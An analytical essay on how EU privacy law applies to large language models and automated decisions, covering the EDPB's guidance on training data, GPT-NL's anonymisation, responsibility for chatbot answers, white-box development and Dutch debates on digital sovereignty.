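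Filters also miss some personal data. The privacy researcher Desfontaines points out that people talk to chatbots in ordinary language, so there is no way to define when an answer contains personal data or when a question is an attempt to obtain it.

Machine unlearning, which would remove selected information from a trained model, could make LLMs more like search engines. In July 2026 the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) still stated that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model". They treat unlearning as a longer-term measure that might replace output filters or retraining once it can guarantee deletion.

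The EU Court has meanwhile required another kind of intermediary to check sensitive data before publication. In *Russmedia* (December 2025), an unknown person posted an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace, using a woman's photographs and telephone number and falsely presenting her as offering sexual services. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. The Court held that the marketplace was a controller and had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. It also had to check beforehand whether the advertiser was the person described or had that person's explicit consent, unless another exception applied.

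After *Russmedia*, developers cannot assume that every intermediary may wait for a complaint before acting. The ruling doesn't settle what developers themselves must do, because a company that scrapes billions of pages, unlike a marketplace dealing with an advertiser, has nobody to ask for proof of identity. But developers do choose which sites to scrape. The woman's complaint came too late to stop the copying, and a request about a model can similarly come too late once the model is trained.

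In its draft guidelines, the EDPB accepts that *GC v CNIL* can be relevant to LLM training, which brings it closer to Moerel and Storm than its taskforce was in 2024. But it limits this to special-category data that the developer did not intend to collect and could not reliably detect beforehand. The activity must also resemble that of a search engine. Even then, in addition to Moerel and Storm's check on request, the developer must filter its sources, delete sensitive data as soon as it identifies them, test whether attackers can extract them from the model, and monitor the model's answers.

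Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) criticises the EDPB for not always adjusting its requirements to reflect its own admission that models cannot easily unlearn. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The Digital Omnibus would add two rules on AI training to the GDPR. Developers could rely on legitimate interest if they applied enhanced safeguards and gave people an unconditional right to opt out. They could also process "residual" special-category data, meaning data that remained despite their efforts to avoid it. They would have to remove any such data they found or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

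Moerel criticised both proposals in a February 2026 opinion piece for the IAPP. She accepts an opt-out when a company trains a model on its own users' data, because it knows its users and can contact them. Regulators were already moving in this direction. In May 2025 the Irish authority let Meta train AI models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts after the company agreed to clearer notices, an easier objection form and filters. Two days later a court in Cologne declined to stop Meta. The British regulator accepted similar safeguards from LinkedIn in September, although the Dutch authority had serious concerns about LinkedIn's plans.

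A company that scrapes the web has no such contact with the people in its data. Moerel argues that it would need a worldwide opt-out database, and that people who had never heard of it would lose protection. She asks whether everything would be allowed if her 80-year-old grandmother forgot to opt out. The proposal would still require safeguards for people who don't opt out. But her practical objection is strong, and she notes that the CNIL dropped its own suggestion of an opt-out database for scraping. The EDPB's July draft still includes opt-out lists among the measures a developer can choose.

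Her second objection concerns data that developers keep on purpose. To make a model useful, a developer would want it to learn that the Pope is Catholic and repeat this in answers. Because the developer wants to keep this information about his religion, it is not residual, and neither the proposed exception nor the EDPB's reading of *GC v CNIL* covers it. The developer can instead use the exception for facts that people have clearly made public themselves, but that exception is harder to rely on for an illness or a criminal investigation that journalists uncovered.

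The amendments were still pending in June 2026, and the EDPB based its July draft on the existing law. Until the EU adopts the amendments, a developer that deliberately keeps such facts has to rely on the existing exceptions or on Moerel and Storm's broader reading of the ruling.

### GPT-NL as a practical test

In the same opinion piece, Moerel presents GPT-NL as avoiding many of these problems. She warns that publicly accessible information is not necessarily in the public domain, since people share things on social media for a particular audience and others publish private details to harm someone. She writes that GPT-NL keeps personal data only about people with a Wikipedia page, and only about their public role. The piece's author note mentions her Tilburg professorship but not her work for the project. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) reports that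 she advised the project on its legal architecture, and TNO credits her legal expertise with making it possible.

The project's technical documents support much of her description. *Data Curation Pipeline* (de Oliveira Filho, Roncea and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that anonymises or removes information identifying non-public individuals before training. In *De waarde van een Nederlands taalmodel*, GPT-NL's product manager, Lensink, outlined an early plan for doing this. Software would first delete items with a recognisable format, such as telephone numbers and email addresses, then detect names and replace those of non-public individuals. The plan also included an opt-out for names, although Moerel later rejected opt-outs as a way to protect people whose data a developer has scraped.

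Moerel overstates the case when she says that GPT-NL uses only opt-in datasets and no scraped data. Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* that the public part of the training data includes text from Common Crawl, a large archive of scraped web pages. The team kept only pages under licences that permit commercial reuse and filtered them strictly. It also used translated YouTube transcripts. The licences allow the team to copy the text but don't show that the people mentioned in it agreed to its use, so their protection depends on the anonymisation.

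GPT-NL won a Dutch privacy award in January 2026. Privacy First's *Nederlandse Privacy Awards 2026 Juryrapport* (2026) calls it the first LLM in the world that demonstrably complies with the GDPR. The jury of privacy experts judged entries and video pitches, so its praise is weaker evidence of compliance than an audit or a regulator's decision would be.

The team has also run into the limits Moerel describes. It originally wanted publishers and other data providers to be able to withdraw at any time, but TNO found that it could not keep retraining the model for individual requests. A provider that leaves can have its content blocked from the answers or receive payment until the next version comes out. Customers install GPT-NL on their own computers, so TNO would also have to make sure they all switched to the new version. If John Smith's details turned up in an answer, each customer would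 likewise have to install the fix.

According to CENL's *KB becomes launching partner of GPT-NL* (2026), the first version of GPT-NL has been in beta since February 2026. Its first test users included the Ministry of the Interior and the Netherlands Forensic Institute, and the national library planned a study until mid-November. TNO scheduled a wider release for the second half of the year. GPT-NL deliberately keeps facts about public figures. Where those facts concern health or religion, it needs an exception that neither the EDPB's draft nor the Omnibus proposal provides.

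## Assigning responsibility for algorithms in companies and the state

Moerel and Storm want people to direct their requests at a chatbot's answers, so someone has to be responsible for handling those requests. If a chatbot reveals John Smith's depression, responsibility could fall on the person who typed the question, the company that offers the chatbot or the developer of its underlying model.

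### Users and providers of chatbots

The Hamburg DPA's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) gives the example of a person who enters their name into an organisation's chatbot and gets false information. The authority rules out requests about the model itself, so it directs the person to the organisation that runs the chatbot. That organisation must give access to the data, correct it and, where the GDPR requires, erase it.

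In *Data subjects as controllers* (September 2024), Moerel and Storm asked what would happen if a consumer who uses a chatbot directly were the controller. The GDPR's household exemption would often apply, because the law does not cover purely personal activities. Neither the consumer nor the provider would then have a duty to respond to the person named in the chatbot's answer, leaving that person with nobody to turn to.

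Moerel and Storm hold the provider responsible, because users have no real influence over a chatbot beyond choosing to use it. They rely on the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce, which said a provider can't use its terms and conditions to make users responsible for what they type. A company that opens a chatbot to the public has to expect personal data in the prompts. Social networks also once argued that users were responsible for the data they published. In 2009 the Article 29 Working Party decided that the networks were controllers. It treated users as controllers only in some cases, such as when they acted for a company or pursued commercial, political or charitable goals.

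The Hamburg paper never calls consumers controllers. It addresses companies and public authorities and refers to the "responsible provider or deployer". Moerel and Storm are therefore objecting to a consequence they drew from the paper themselves, although the paper leaves the consumer's position open. Their answer also has limits, because users are sometimes responsible. A recruiter who pastes applicants' CVs into a chatbot is acting for a business and is responsible for that use, and someone who posts a chatbot's profile of a neighbour online is responsible for publishing it. In both cases the provider remains responsible for what its own service does with the data.

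### Explaining and justifying a decision

When the GDPR was new, scholars disagreed about whether it entitled people to an explanation of an automated decision. Article 22 gives them the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Only a recital mentions an explanation, and recitals are not binding. Moerel and Storm (2018), in *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, argued that people do have a right to an explanation, because Article 22 lists only minimum safeguards. But they thought the debate missed the more important duty to justify the decision.

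A lender, for example, must tell applicants in advance that software will assess them, and roughly how. If it rejects someone, it might explain that the applicant earns €50,000 and would have got the loan with €60,000. To justify the rejection, it would also have to show that income is a meaningful and non-discriminatory basis for the decision. A clear explanation can still reveal an unlawful rule, for instance that the software marked the applicant down for belonging to an ethnic minority. Moerel and Storm add that the lender owes this justification under the GDPR's accountability principle, whether or not the applicant complains.

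The EU Court has since settled much of the dispute in their favour. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a formula would not. In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), the Court had already held that a credit agency takes an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on its score, so Article 22 applies to the agency even though the lender formally refuses the customer.

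Moerel and Storm go too far in concluding that an algorithm "may not be a 'black box'", meaning a system whose reasoning nobody can follow. They argue that a company can't tell applicants what would have changed a decision unless it knows the rules behind it. But the company can change a detail in the application, such as income, and rerun the system to see when the decision changes. The legal and technical scholars who proposed this kind of explanation presented it as a way to avoid opening the black box. Because such an explanation doesn't show that the rules are fair, Moerel and Storm's case for understandable systems is stronger when it rests on the need to justify decisions.

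### White-box development

Moerel calls her method for building such systems white-box development. Moerel's ONE Conference profile lists a Tilburg session on "10 steps for white box development", but gives only the title. The closest published version has five steps, which SCL's *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (2018) numbers in its reprint of the article:

1. Document the design before development begins.
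2. Check that the training data are representative, accurate and up to date, and remove unlawful bias from them.
3. Review the results at set stages, and remove correlations that cannot justify a decision.
4. Consider whether the algorithm could prevent discrimination, for example by hiding names and schools when it selects CVs.
5. Make sure that others can audit the algorithm.

The second step contains most of the practical advice. Developers should decide beforehand which characteristics matter for a job, and each one must "pass the smell test". Moerel and Storm mention a correlation between good job performance and using a browser that didn't come with the computer, such as Firefox. An employer probably could not defend rejecting applicants for using the preinstalled browser, even if the correlation is real.

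To remove bias, Moerel and Storm suggest deleting group labels and close proxies such as neighbourhood, although Moerel argued the same year that developers need the labels to find bias. Developers can do both if they keep the labels for testing and withhold them from the model. Another suggestion is harder to reconcile with deleting the labels, because it uses them to change the data. If a test underrates women, developers would divide the men's and women's scores into bands, such as the top 5% of each, and give everyone in the same band the same median score. This corrects the bias only if the test causes the difference between the groups. It also treats two people with the same original score differently because of their sex, which may be unlawful.

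Tilburg University's *AI & Law*, an executive programme that Moerel co-directs, includes the question of when such corrections become unequal treatment. In its 2024–25 edition, Moerel and Storm taught white-box development as a way to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The steps match many of those requirements:

| Step | Closest duty under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Documented design | Technical documentation, complete before the system goes on the market and kept up to date |
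| Checks on training data | Data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible |
| Review of results | Risk management throughout the system's life, covering health and safety as well as fundamental rights |
| Use against discrimination | No equivalent duty |
| Auditability | Automatic logs of the system's operation |
| No separate step | Human oversight by people who can understand, override and stop the system |

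The missing step on human oversight matters because a well-documented system can still make a mistake that only an attentive employee would notice. Moerel and Storm mention human intervention, but as a right of the person affected under the GDPR, whereas the AI Act requires providers to design for oversight before anyone complains. The Act also requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation that uses it to interpret its output. It doesn't require a white box, which leaves room for models that nobody fully understands. The programme covers ways to explain decisions "if the AI is a black box", so Moerel's teaching is less absolute than the 2018 article.

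Moerel and Storm also wrote their steps for controllers, but most of the corresponding duties under the AI Act fall on providers. A bank that buys a scoring system can't check the training data unless the supplier cooperates, so it has to secure that cooperation in the contract.

Moerel has written far more about the GDPR than about the design of the AI Act. In *Digital Sovereignty and the Changing Landscape of AI & Privacy Laws* (Management Events, 2021), an interview from the year the Commission proposed the Act, she predicted that other countries would study the draft and prepare their own laws, as they had after the GDPR. South Korea has since adopted a general AI law, but the EU has postponed its own strictest rules. Her prediction doesn't show whether she thinks the Act divides responsibility well between providers and the organisations that use their systems.

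### What directors have to decide

A developer can follow every step and still build something the company should not use. Corporate digital responsibility makes the board responsible for that decision. It extends corporate social responsibility to data and technology, so that a company considers how its systems affect people even where the law requires nothing. In the Management Events interview, Moerel similarly calls legal compliance a minimum and says trust matters more. She recommends one strong security and privacy programme for the whole company, since about 130 countries already had broad privacy laws and a company can't design its systems separately for each.

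Moerel also wants companies to look beyond individual projects. When a company considers moving a service to the cloud, it compares a large provider's better security and functions with the risks of that project. Each decision may be justified, but together they can leave the company, and eventually the country, dependent on a few suppliers. She calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which sensible individual choices damage something everyone needs. She addressed the advice to chief information security officers, but only the board can weigh the combined effect of all the projects.

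The Tilburg University programme also questions how companies usually control risk. In the "three lines of defence" model, business units manage their own risks, a compliance department monitors them and internal auditors check both. One session, whose teacher the programme does not name, calls this model unsuitable for digital innovation because new technology raises questions that the rules don't yet answer, and business teams that have always relied on compliance staff have lost the habit of making ethical judgements themselves. The compliance department can then only reject the project. The session proposes putting compliance experts in the innovation team and making the whole team responsible. That should reveal problems earlier, but experts who help to build a system are less able to judge it independently, so the internal auditors become more important.

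The Dutch Corporate Governance Code covers technology in general terms and doesn't prescribe how to test or explain an algorithm. It asks the management board of a listed company to consider the impact of new technologies and changing business models when setting strategy. The audit committee, which prepares the supervisory board's decisions, must look at the company's use of information technology, including cybersecurity risks. Since the 2025 update, the management board must also state how much certainty its systems provide that it has operational and compliance risks under control. Moerel sits on the Monitoring Committee, which agrees changes to the text with organisations representing companies, investors and employees, so the Code isn't a statement of her own views.

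Dutch law requires listed companies to follow the Code or explain in their annual report why they don't. This works reasonably well for provisions that outsiders can check, such as the length of a director's term, but less well for a duty to consider new technology. A board can comply with that duty by discussing AI once a year, and then it doesn't have to explain anything. The report is mainly for shareholders, who may gain from a system that treats customers or applicants unfairly. The Code also doesn't apply to unlisted companies or to foreign suppliers listed elsewhere. At worst, the outcome resembles the "mechanical proceduralism" that Moerel criticises in data protection. The new statement on risks is more promising, because directors put their names to a claim that may later be shown to be false.

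### Digital dependence and the state

In *Reflecties over digitale soevereiniteit* (2020), Moerel and Paul Timmers, a former European Commission official who now works on digital policy at universities, examined the same problem of dependence at the national level. They call digital autonomy "digital sovereignty" and define it broadly to include the long-term future of the economy, society and democracy as well as control over computer systems and data. They distinguish it from self-sufficiency, which they consider unnecessary and usually out of reach for the Netherlands and Europe.

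One of their examples concerns the German federal police, who stored recordings from officers' body cameras in Amazon's cloud. The federal data protection authority objected in 2019 that American law could give American authorities access to the recordings. The police were responsible for the data, and the authority wanted them to use a private German cloud, but the government's answers to parliament showed that they could not yet move the recordings to an alternative.

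Moerel and Timmers also quote the Council of State, the government's highest advisory body. It warned in 2018 that fully automated decisions by public authorities may leave citizens unable to find out which rules the computer applied, and that citizens may have to prove their innocence when the system is wrong. Digital sovereignty solves only part of this problem. It gives a state the control it needs to correct its systems, but the state also has to justify what they do. The Dutch tax authority, for example, used nationality as an indicator in a system that selected childcare benefit applications for closer checks. A Dutch cloud would not have prevented this, because the fault lay in the authority's choice of indicator.

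According to the abstract of the English version, *Reflections on Digital Sovereignty*, the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, but they can no longer protect their digital sovereignty alone, and the EU has only a limited mandate to do it for them. In the Netherlands, ministries work separately and don't know enough about the country's dependencies. Moerel and Timmers therefore proposed a digital affairs coordinator directly under the prime minister, with a budget and the power to carry out decisions.

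The Cyber Security Council took up the subject in May 2021. According to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch must up level of home-grown cyber security* (2021), its advice warned of dependence on companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Security Management's *Digitale soevereiniteit van Nederland onder druk* summarises the measures it wanted the government to start at once:

- secure three basic facilities: a cloud that respects sovereignty, safe communication networks, and encryption that can withstand quantum computers;
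- introduce a framework for assessing digital autonomy in cybersecurity;
- raise awareness of the subject;
- make it easier to turn Dutch research into products;
- take an active part in EU policy and use the available EU funding.

Like Moerel and Timmers before it, the Council wanted the cabinet to take charge. Encryption was an urgent problem even though no quantum computer could yet break it. As Moerel told Management Events, foreign states already intercept encrypted messages and store them until they can decrypt them.

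The government replied within a month, in answers to parliamentary questions that the Tweede Kamer (2021) published. The justice minister agreed that some dependencies could threaten public interests, but called autonomy a means, not an end. He wanted to avoid protectionism and to weigh the costs of each measure against its benefits. He pointed to work already under way, including a rule that mobile networks may use only trusted suppliers in critical parts. He did not respond to the call for leadership at cabinet level. He also said that the government kept no complete record of which vital processes depended on foreign suppliers, because there were too many suppliers to make one realistic. A risk-based policy is sensible, but the government can't know where the risks are concentrated without a record of at least the most important suppliers.

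FSFE's *Dutch Digital Autonomy must be based on Free Software and Open Standards* (2021) objected that the Council's advice gave open standards and free software only a marginal role. Moerel does value common standards. In the 2021 interview she explained that GAIA-X, a European cloud project, was meant to make different providers' services work together, not to exclude foreign providers. Free software would go further than common standards, because the state could inspect and change the code.

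The opposite objection is that autonomy policy turns into protectionism. *Understanding Digital Sovereignty in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* calls full self-sufficiency neither feasible nor desirable and warns that even moving towards it may be dangerous. Moerel and Timmers also reject self-sufficiency, so the disagreement is about how much independence is worth the drawbacks. The founder of a Dutch hosting company told Computer Weekly that Europe has no full alternative to Amazon or Microsoft and will need years to build one. Moerel acknowledges that large public clouds often offer better security. A government that leaves them too early could pay more and become easier to attack, which would defeat the purpose of the Council's advice.

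Contracts are a cheaper first step. According to Digital Watch's *Netherlands faces rising digital sovereignty threat, data authority warns*, the Dutch data protection authority wants all government contracts to include sovereignty criteria and a right to leave immediately if the supplier is sold abroad. It also wants public bodies to design services so that they can change supplier smoothly, which the German police could not do. These measures don't exclude foreign companies, but a right to leave is of little use without another suitable supplier, and the authority also asks for a government cloud under Dutch control.

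The government has moved closer to the Council's position. NL Digital Government now lists digital resilience and autonomy as a priority, with a single approach across government and less dependence on a few suppliers. In 2026, Moerel called for Europe to build its own technology, which goes further than better contracts. GPT-NL is a small-scale example because it can run without a foreign cloud, though its customers' computers still need chips designed outside Europe.
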